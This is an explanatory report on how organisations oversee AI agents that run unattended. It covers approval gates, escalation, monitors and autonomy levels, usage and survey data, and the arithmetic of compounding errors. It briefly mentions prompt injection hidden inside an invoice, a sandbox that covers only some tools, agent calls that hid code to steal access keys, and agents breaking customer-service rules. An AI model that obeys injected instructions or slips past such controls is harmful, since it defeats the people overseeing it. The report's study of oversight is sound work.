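# Why AI agents that run unattended are rarely fully autonomous: human oversight, procurement and legal review

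## What does it mean for an AI agent to run unattended, and where can people still be involved?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can search a company's files, run code, send messages or move money, and keep going for minutes or hours. Many organisations now run agents with nobody watching, but few let an agent complete every kind of action without a person being involved. The engineers who build the agent and the procurement, security and legal staff who must approve it need to know who that person is and what they can still stop. These details also matter when deciding who is responsible if the agent causes harm.

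*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. This covers both a manager who approves every payment before it is sent and an auditor who reads a list of past payments on Friday, although only the manager can stop a payment before it is sent.

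For example, a manufacturing company might use an agent to process invoices that suppliers send by email. At two o'clock each night, the agent opens the new invoices and reads the supplier, amount, order number and bank account on each. It compares each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If everything matches, the agent can pay the supplier through the company's bank. Likely problems are that a supplier bills twice, an invoice lists 100 parts when 80 arrived, or a fraudster sends a convincing invoice with a new account number.

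### The working loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works through a job. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to run. The program runs any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control then goes back to the user.

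In the invoice agent, the model might output a request for purchase order 4417, then one for the delivery record, then one for a payment of €3,200. Each request is text that names a tool and the details to fill in. Other software carries it out or refuses it, so the model never deals with the bank directly. An approval gate can be placed between the request and its execution, where the agent must stop until a person accepts or rejects the proposed action.

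Engineers call the surrounding software the harness. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists it as one of an agent's four parts, along with the model, the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) says that harnesses in production also cap the number of steps, the cost of each step and the running time. Often, a user sets some permissions, a project team sets others, and the organisation sets rules that no project can override.

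A limit on an agent can be an instruction to the model or a rule in the software. The model may fail to follow an instruction such as "Never pay a new account without asking", but a payment tool that rejects unknown accounts will block the payment whatever the model produces. Rules in software can have gaps too. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex (a walled-off area that limits which files and networks the agent can reach) covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

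Sources define a step differently. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's reply, and one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts single tool calls in its analysis of customers' agents, because the company has no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked developers how many "steps or cycles" their system could run before it needed input from a user. Processing one invoice might take six tool calls, or count as one cycle of reading, matching and paying, or be a small part of a single turn that covers the whole night's batch. A figure such as "ten steps without a person" therefore means little unless the source defines a step. The single tool call is the most useful unit for oversight because it is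 the smallest action a person can approve or refuse.

### Capability, permission and attention

People often use "autonomous" to describe three separate things about an agent: how well it does the work, what it is allowed to do, and whether anyone is watching it. Any of these can change without the others changing.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This makes autonomy a design decision, which even a very capable model does not settle. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run in the background all day without supervision, so it is highly autonomous even though it can do almost nothing. An agent with many powerful tools has little autonomy if it asks its user before each step. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting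 Systems*, add that a weak model can hold broad credentials. For example, a crude invoice script with the bank password is more dangerous than an excellent matching agent with read-only access.

Zhu and Cai also warn against treating a capability score as permission to leave an agent unattended. One common measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, based on how long it takes a person, that a model completes successfully half the time. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how many hours a company can safely leave an agent alone. A finance department, for example, would not accept a 50 per cent success rate on payments.

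Attention is the fact that "unattended" describes. Unattended operation means running without a person watching. Full autonomy means completing a whole task, including its consequential actions, with no human decision before, during or after. (The decisions that count are about the task in hand; somebody always chose to install the agent.)

An agent can run unattended overnight without being fully autonomous. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, an announcement about the company's coding agent, gives the example of a nightly job that takes the top bug from the tracker at 2am, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. A draft pull request is a proposed change to the code that doesn't affect the product until a person accepts it. Anthropic's documentation for scheduled tasks also describes how runs can stop partway and wait for the user. The pattern is common outside coding.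 Of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, 15 could run without anyone waiting for the answer, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. Seven of those 15 involved human review on a relaxed timetable.

The invoice agent could work the same way. It prepares 140 payments by four in the morning, and a finance manager releases them at nine. If the company changes one permission so that the agent itself pays matched invoices under €500, and nobody checks them later, the agent is fully autonomous for those invoices only. Full autonomy is therefore easier to judge for each task than for the whole agent.

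Official definitions are looser. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reproduces a 2005 definition from NIST, the American standards institute, under which a system is fully autonomous if it is expected to accomplish its mission "within a defined scope ...". An agent that only sorts invoices into folders could meet that test. The EU's AI Act refers to "some degree of independence" from human involvement and sets no threshold for full autonomy, so an agent that waits for approval can still count as an AI system with autonomy.

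### Six places for a person

An organisation can place people at six points in an agent's work. For the invoice agent they come out as follows.

| Oversight placement | What the person sees | What the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the scope beforehand | Kinds of action, systems and sums, but no actual invoice | Anything outside the limits, such as a payment above €10,000 |
| Approving a plan | The intended method for tonight's batch | A bad method, such as paying before checking deliveries |
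| Approving single actions | One proposed payment, with supplier, amount and account | That payment |
| Receiving escalated cases | Only invoices that meet a trigger, such as a changed bank account | Mistakes in those invoices |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Actions as they happen | Payments that have not yet left |
| Reviewing afterwards | Completed payments, all or a sample | A repeat of the mistake, and sometimes the final loss |

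People can set an agent's scope before it starts, which requires nobody's attention while it runs. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), places this step early in the guidance, advising organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to define the checkpoints that need human approval. A company can write these limits down as a delegation of authority, which states what the agent may do, may not do and must refer to a person. The weakness is that whoever writes the limits judges categories of action rather than individual cases, so a false invoice for €900 that uses a known supplier's name and matches a real order would fall within them.

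Plan approval moves the decision closer to the actual work. Anthropic added a mode to Claude Code in which the agent presents its whole plan and the user can edit it before the agent acts, partly because users tune out repeated requests for permission. But the person approving a plan may have no chance to consider problems that only appear during the work. In Anthropic's example, an agent filing travel expenses finds halfway through that the system has flagged a hotel bill for exceeding a price cap the agent did not know about.

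Approving actions one at a time gives people the firmest control over each action. Claude's users can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so an agent can read a calendar freely but have to ask before it sends an invitation. Approvers tend to miss the combined effect of the actions, however. Zhu and Cai point out that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to something impermissible, as ten unremarkable payments to one supplier might. Approval also causes delays. If the agent needs approval at 2.10am, the payment waits until morning. Too many requests cause approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention, and experiments are needed to show whether they still catch errors under those conditions.

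With escalation, people don't have to review most cases. Zhou and colleagues list typical triggers for escalation: sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or confidence below a threshold. Some triggers are fixed rules in the harness, such as a monetary limit. Others depend on the model's output, as when an agent stops to ask a question. These stops are less like safety checks than they may sound. When Anthropic classified why Claude Code stops, it found that 35 per cent of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11 per cent were to seek approval or confirmation before an action.

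If an agent refers cases to a person only when a rule is triggered, that person never sees the mistakes that don't trigger it. To deal with this, some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second model score each answer. Experts receive the low-scoring answers, plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones to catch mistakes that the second model scored highly.

When an agent runs unattended, nobody monitors it as it works. Monitoring is useful only if a person can step in quickly enough to prevent or correct a mistake. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often, which suits code because a user can usually undo a bad edit. Someone watching an agent make an instant bank transfer has no such chance to correct it, and pressing stop prevents only later payments. Zhu and Cai caution against treating an available takeover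 button as proof of effective control.

After-the-fact review needs records. Zhou and colleagues describe logs of every model call, tool call and decision branch, which let a reviewer trace a payment back to the document behind it. They also use "post-execution review" for cases in which a person inspects the agent's results before the system commits them. This is in effect an approval gate, because the engineer who reads the 2am bug fix can reject it without having to undo anything. Review after the results are committed is too late to prevent a mistake, so an auditor who finds a wrong payment on Friday has to ask for the money back.

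A company can involve people at more than one point. For example, it might give an invoice agent a €10,000 limit, have it escalate every changed bank account to a person, and have staff check a weekly sample of the rest. The choice of combination depends on risk, cost and the staff available.

### The five user roles

A widely used vocabulary comes from Feng and colleagues, who sort agents into five levels by the user's role. They keep the model, the tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) constant and change only that role.

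- As an operator, the user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page, and takes no action unless the user invokes it or approves its suggestion.
- As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, can edit what it produces and can take over at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
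- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action. The user can list those actions in advance.
- As an observer, the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to sort agents by risk. It traces this kind of scale back to a much older one, with ten levels, that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment.

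The roles do not correspond one-to-one with the six placements. "Approver" covers both approval gates and escalated cases. Fixing the scope and reviewing afterwards have no matching role, because the scheme describes the user's dealings with the agent, and somebody else may set the limits or audit the results. Feng and colleagues count an agent at the observer level as fully autonomous even if an auditor checks all its payments a week later, but the stricter definition above does not. Their "user" is whoever issues the request, which can be another AI agent, so an agent with an approver may have no human approver. When a vendor uses the term, it is worth asking whether the approver is a person. The survey by Pan and colleagues also offered "operator", "approver" and "observer" as answers, but with its own definitions and a fourth role, "optimizer", so its answers do not translate directly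 into the five levels.

### The people and bodies involved

In the invoice example, the user is the accounts clerk who gives the agent its work. The reviewer is whoever approves payments, handles escalated cases or checks the sample, perhaps a finance manager. In many products, one person is both the user and the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents that ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer. The business owner is the head of finance, who answers for the payment process and signs the delegation of authority.

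The security team decides which credentials the agent holds and assesses how it might be attacked, for instance through prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the model inside an invoice. The legal team reads the contract and works out which laws apply, while procurement runs the purchase. The vendor supplies the agent or its underlying model, and EU law calls the responsible supplier the provider. The manufacturing company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. Singapore's framework, as summarised on Mondaq, recommends dividing responsibility explicitly among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and using contracts with outside parties to set terms for security, performance and data protection.

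None of these lists includes the suppliers waiting to be paid. Zhu and Cai distinguish such people from those who delegate to an agent or operate it, and argue that they need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. A supplier whose invoice the agent wrongly rejects at 2am has no approval screen and depends on someone at the company answering the phone.

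## How much autonomy do organisations give the agents they run?

Companies seldom publish what they let their agents do. Most of the evidence comes from developers who agreed to talk to researchers, a large vendor that analysed its own logs, and executives who answered surveys. These sources measured different things, and none counted the tasks that agents complete with full autonomy.

### What developers reported in 2025

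Pan and colleagues studied agents in use between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams whose systems already served real users, 14 in production and six in pilots. Their online survey of 47 optional questions drew 306 responses from people who build agents. The main survey results cover only the 86 systems in production or pilot, so "deployed" in this study includes pilots.

Sixty of those developers said how many steps their agent takes before a person has to intervene. About 41 of them (68 per cent) said at most about ten, including about 28 (47 per cent) who said fewer than five. The other 19 or so said their agents ran for longer. Even if the 60 had been a random sample, the 68 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

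These counts are better evidence of how long agents run than of how much control people have, because an agent may stop to ask a question rather than to seek approval.

In 16 of the 20 cases described in the interviews, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model works out how to do each step, but the overall goals stay the same. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with automated tests.

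A fixed workflow limits what an agent can decide, but it doesn't necessarily involve a person. An invoice agent that always reads, matches and pays is still fully autonomous if nobody approves or checks the payments. The 16 cases therefore don't show that 16 agents were supervised. Of the 31 developers who answered a question about evaluation, 74 per cent relied on people to check the agent's output, which is more direct evidence of supervision. However, that figure includes experts who test an agent during development as well as staff who check its work in daily use.

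Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their professional network and recruited survey respondents at AI events, through an online course and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers describe their findings as a record of leading-edge practice rather than of agents everywhere. If so, ordinary companies in 2025 probably gave their agents no more freedom than these teams did. But the step counts may be too low for late 2026, because the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and much stronger models have since overtaken them.

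### What Anthropic's logs contain

A vendor can observe agents' behaviour directly, without relying on what developers remember or choose to disclose. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through its public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

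Claude made these classifications by reading each call along with its instructions and conversation history. When Anthropic's staff checked its work, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. One cause of these errors was text that a person had written but the agent was only moderating or analysing. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

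Claude may also have made the opposite error and missed human oversight, because it had access only to what passed through the API. If an agent prepares a payment file and a finance manager approves it in the bank's own software, the agent's calls may look unsupervised. The 27 per cent of calls with no visible person are therefore good evidence that agents often act without step-by-step human involvement, but weaker evidence that nobody checks the result.

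The sample is drawn from individual calls, so a coding agent that edits files 300 times in an afternoon is 100 times as likely to appear in it as an agent that makes three payments. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Irreversible actions were a small share partly because code is easy to change back, but they still amounted to about 8,000 calls in the sample. The 73 per cent is an average over all calls, so it cannot be used to work out how many of those 8,000 a person had approved.

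Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. It published the groups with the highest averages, including these:

| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
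| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

In these examples the riskier work has less autonomy, as one would expect if people supervise where mistakes are serious. But the examples are extremes, and other groups don't follow this pattern. The riskiest group on Anthropic's list, which involved hiding code to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many such calls were security tests, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

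A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic studied whole sessions of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as users moving from approving actions to monitoring them.

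That reading is plausible, but the data do not settle it. New users have to approve each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they disliked. Interruptions aren't always safety checks. In Anthropic's breakdown of the reasons for them, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption rate of 9 per cent also doesn't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91 per cent of turns.

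The median of those turns lasted about 45 seconds, so a user could easily have waited for it to finish. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about 12 for users who seemed expert in the task and about five for novices.

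In coding, then, people keep most control over the goal and leave most decisions about the method to the agent. The agent doesn't ask before each step, but it isn't fully autonomous, because the user sets the direction and returns about four times in a typical session.

Both of Anthropic's Claude Code analyses cover only interactive sessions, in which a user exchanges messages with the agent. They leave out jobs that run on a schedule or inside other software, such as a nightly bug fix. Anthropic says these jobs make up a substantial share of activity and that measuring them is a priority. They are also the most likely to run with nobody watching, so the best available usage data are weakest on unattended operation.

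### What executives say they allow

KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, surveys executives at large American companies every quarter. When asked how they manage the risks of agents, executives can choose an approach in which a person validates outputs but does not oversee each action or decision. In the *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), published that September, 42 per cent chose this approach, up from 25 per cent in the previous quarter. The share reached 57 per cent in the *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), then fell to 52 per cent in the *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), where it was still the most common approach.

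It is hard to say whether the rise means more human control or less, because companies that now check only the results would give the same answer whether they used to approve every action or check nothing. The answer also doesn't show whether a person checks an output before it takes effect or afterwards. The 2026 surveys asked about plans for the next six to 12 months, so their results include intentions as well as current practice.

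Other answers in the series show caution more clearly. In the third quarter of 2025, 61 per cent of respondents said they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight, up from 45 per cent. At the end of that year, 60 per cent of the companies KPMG surveyed restricted agents' access to sensitive data without human oversight. In early 2026, 43 or 44 per cent (KPMG gives both figures) had identified high-risk uses in which an agent may not make decisions autonomously. In the latest wave, from September 2026, KPMG put the share with such a ban at 49 per cent.

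Small changes in these figures deserve little weight, because the survey for the second quarter of 2026 had 204 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. All the respondents came from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. The 51 per cent without a firm-wide ban do not necessarily let agents act freely, since some may require approval everywhere and others may use no agents for high-risk work.

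KPMG reports that 62 per cent of organisations were deploying agents in September 2026, up from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, although in one passage it describes the newer figure more loosely as the share building, testing or deploying them. Organisations have not obviously relaxed their restrictions on high-risk decisions as use has grown.

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked a narrower question about changes to live software and systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results for respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75 per cent already let some changes that passed automated tests go live without human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August, the figure was 56 per cent.

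The August total combines 32 per cent who already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with 24 per cent who were working towards it. Another 42 per cent expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20 per cent in July. The survey did not establish why attitudes had changed, but experience with testing may be one reason for caution. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61 per cent had in the previous year seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers.

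The surveys may not show that organisations changed much between July and August, so the August breakdown is more useful than the apparent trend. Each month's respondents were a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the August group had only 140 people, including some whose organisations had no autonomous agents. More of them were final decision-makers on AI purchases than in July (53 per cent, against 44 per cent). Plumb points out that the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among these decision-makers, from 88 to 61 per cent, so the mix of job roles is probably not the explanation. But the two groups could still have differed by industry, company size or experience with agents. A 19-point change in a month is also fast for companies that would have to redesign their release process.

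Even the 32 per cent were not necessarily running fully autonomous agents. The question covers only approval before release, so a company that releases a change without human review could still have an engineer look at it the next morning.

### How use compares with capability

The models have improved much faster than these permissions have widened. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest evaluations of public models by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original time-horizon plot showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months. The November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer, and models were still gaining quickly on tasks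 whose results software can check.

Comparing a time horizon of several hours with a 45-minute turn in Claude Code may not show that companies use only a small part of what agents can do. Anthropic made a similar comparison in February, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours and the longest one in a thousand turns lasted about 42 minutes. It argued for a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice.

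Anthropic also warned that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, while the length of a turn is how long the agent runs. If an agent's measured limit is five hours of human work and it finishes that work in 40 minutes, it has reached its limit in a 40-minute turn. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences and no user who might interrupt.

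Anthropic also found that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model release. This is better evidence for an overhang than the gap itself, because it suggests that users were gradually trusting the same models with more. Anthropic's other evidence is less convincing. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models would produce that result even if users had been giving every model as much freedom as it could handle.

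METR's checkable tasks also leave out much of what organisations want done. According to Newsroom America's summary of results on less checkable work, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A finance department's decision about whether to dispute an ambiguous invoice may be closer to this work, which needs judgement, than to a coding problem with a set of tests.

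AI companies' use of AI in their own research is a good guide to the upper limit of current autonomy, because they have early access to strong models and staff who know how to use them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed public measures of how much AI research AI performs and how well people can oversee its agents. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was fully autonomous in none of the work that Anthropic measured.

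These ratings again depend on Claude. According to IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. A category's rating can hide variation within it. If people supervise most experiments of one kind, the category would not be rated fully autonomous even if nobody looked at a few of them.

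Most individual actions by Anthropic's agents can pass without a person looking at them, even though people there still supervise every measured kind of work. In August, the agents made more than a billion decisions. An automated monitor checked actions before they ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 went to a person. Staff also see agents' work in other ways, for instance when they read the code or use the results.

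Outside evidence on Anthropic is limited. METR examined the company's research between August and October 2026, using internal data and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk. A summary by Globaia says that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mainly because AI was helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that no AI system can yet design and develop its successor with full autonomy.

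### Where "rarely" is justified

Whether agents are rarely fully autonomous depends on whether autonomy is judged across an agent's whole job or on single tasks. There is good evidence that few agents can take every kind of action their job involves with no human decision at any point. Pan and colleagues found that developers favoured fixed workflows and early stops, and that some required human approval at critical steps in systems that dealt with outside customers. About half of the large companies in KPMG's latest survey had banned autonomous decisions in certain high-risk uses. Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to make its agents more autonomous, rated none of its measured research work as fully autonomous.

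Single tasks are fully autonomous more often than "rarely" suggests. System health checks and meeting reminders do little harm if they go wrong, and Claude's autonomy scores for them were high. People are unlikely to review each one afterwards. An invoice agent that needs a manager to release every payment could still complete most of its nightly tasks, such as sorting emails, with full autonomy.

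Coding lies between these cases. Agents make most of the detailed decisions, and experienced users often let them work without approving each action. Many organisations still want a person to review a change before it goes live, but in VentureBeat's August survey, nearly a third of those with autonomous agents had dropped that requirement for some low-risk changes. Coding is also the field where practice is most likely to have changed since the usage data ended in April 2026, because companies can easily use tests to check work that nobody watched.

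For payments, medical decisions and other work with serious consequences, the evidence is consistent with the claim but limited. Anthropic's sample contains relatively few such actions, and executives' answers are a more reliable guide to policy than to practice. An organisation could ban autonomous high-risk decisions and still have a reviewer who accepts everything the agent proposes. Neither a survey nor a log of tool calls would distinguish that reviewer from one who reads each case carefully.

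## Why do organisations stop short of full autonomy?

There are four common explanations. Agents may make too many mistakes, or companies may have no quick way to tell whether the work is right. An agent with access to live systems may also expose them to attack or accident, and the company may fear lawsuits, fines or embarrassment.

Each explanation leads to a different expectation. If companies limited agents only because agents make mistakes, they would relax the limits as models improved. If the main obstacle were the difficulty of checking agents' work, agents would have the most freedom where software can test it. Security concerns should lead companies to restrict what agents can access, and legal concerns should lead them to restrict work that involves customers or regulated data.

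### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time can still fail most of its long jobs, because a long job may need every step to go right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at any other, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, a ten-step job succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and a 100-step job about 37 per cent. To complete 100-step jobs correctly 99 per cent of the time, the agent would have to get 9,999 steps in every 10,000 right.

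Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that an agent working on METR's software tasks has roughly the same chance of failing during each minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work would therefore have a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. Under Ord's model, tasks that an agent completes 99 per cent of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, so its success rate would be 99 per cent on tasks of about four minutes.

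The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the job and that mistakes are independent, but neither is quite true. A coding agent can make an error without failing the job if it runs a test, sees it fail and fixes the faulty line. If an agent repaired nine in ten of its mistakes, only 0.1 per cent of steps would leave an unrepaired mistake, and a 100-step job would succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

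Errors also tend to cluster. An invoice agent that misreads one supplier's date format will probably misread it on every invoice from that supplier. In the extreme case, the agent gets all 100 steps right on 99 nights and all 100 wrong on the hundredth. Its accuracy per step is still 99 per cent, but its chance of a faultless night is also 99 per cent, instead of the 37 per cent it would be if errors were independent. The drawback is that the bad night produces 100 errors.

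METR's data contain evidence of this clustering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of cases where an agent attempted the same task several times. The attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of these cases, compared with the expected rate of about 60 per cent if the outcomes had been independent.

Ord has since dropped the constant failure rate and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the rate falls during a task. This makes agents better at very long tasks than the constant-rate model suggests, but worse at short ones. Their performance at high reliability standards is also very uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99 per cent horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

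Zhao showed that the data can't establish a falling rate either. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant throughout each task, but higher on hard tasks than on easy ones. Almost all the long tasks it completes will be easy ones, so the average failure rate will appear to fall as tasks get longer.

In four experiments, Zhao also gave open reasoning models the same artificial task at two lengths. Each time, the models were less accurate in the longer version on the steps that both versions shared, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. A company that measures 99 per cent accuracy on short jobs therefore can't assume the same accuracy per step on long ones. The 37 per cent figure is best treated as an illustration of why length matters, not as a forecast for any particular agent.

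### What a checkpoint changes

A human check can stop a bad result from taking effect, and it can also give the agent a chance to correct its work. An approval gate at the end of the 100-step job can only stop bad results. The agent still gets the job right 37 per cent of the time, but a perfect reviewer would block the other 63 per cent of results.

Checks during the job can raise the success rate as well. Suppose a person checks each block of ten steps and sends it back once if it contains an error. A block has about a 9.6 per cent chance of containing an error, and about a 0.9 per cent chance of being wrong on both attempts. All ten blocks are then correct about 91 per cent of the time.

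| 100 steps, each 99 per cent accurate | Chance that the finished work is right |
|---|---|
| No checks | 37% |
| A check every ten steps that catches every faulty block | 91% |
| A check every ten steps that catches half the faulty blocks | 58% |

These figures assume that the second attempt is independent of the first. If the agent misread a date format, it may do so again unless the reviewer explains the problem. The gap between 91 and 58 per cent also shows how much a checkpoint depends on the reviewer.

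Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed deliberately limited the number of steps an agent could take. They cited the complexity of the problem and the unpredictability of the agent's plans. They also cited response time, which has nothing to do with trust.

### Whether companies are too cautious

Anthropic suggests there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that agents could handle more work than companies let them do. If that is right, companies limit agents more because they are unfamiliar with them than because the agents lack ability, and they are missing out on useful work as a result.

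Some of the gap between ability and use may have other causes. Turns outside the longest 1 per cent stayed about the same length, and many jobs are short. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If a run is shorter because the agent stopped to ask a question, that doesn't mean the user refused to let it continue.

A more serious objection is that an agent's average success rate is a poor guide to how much its rare failures will cost. An invoice agent that makes 140 payments a night and gets 99.9 per cent of them right will make about one wrong payment a week. If that is usually a €40 duplicate that the supplier will refund, it isn't worth paying a manager to read 980 invoices a week to catch it. If the success rate is the same but the wrong payment could send €40,000 to a fraudster, the review is worth paying for.

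In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' reliability had kept pace with their accuracy. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and a simulated customer service desk, with five attempts at each task. One measure was consistency, calculated for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

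Consistency was low for every model, so a successful trial is weak evidence that an agent will succeed at the same task again. Overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains in the customer service results and almost none in the general assistant results. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

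Their results on severe failures are more encouraging. The newest models broke the customer service rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The researchers left these results out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. However, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the error a finance department would fear most. The customer service test also had only 26 tasks, too few to show how often very rare failures occur.

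Anthropic accepts part of this objection, noting that a single error can have significant consequences and that its averages can hide risky uses. The overhang could well be real for work that is easy to undo but much smaller for payments.

### What builders put first

Pan and colleagues asked developers of deployed agents to rank five kinds of challenge, and 29 answered. Eleven ranked core technical performance first, five ranked compliance and user trust first, and one ranked transparency and governance first. The other 12 put either data and model integrity or system integration and validation first.

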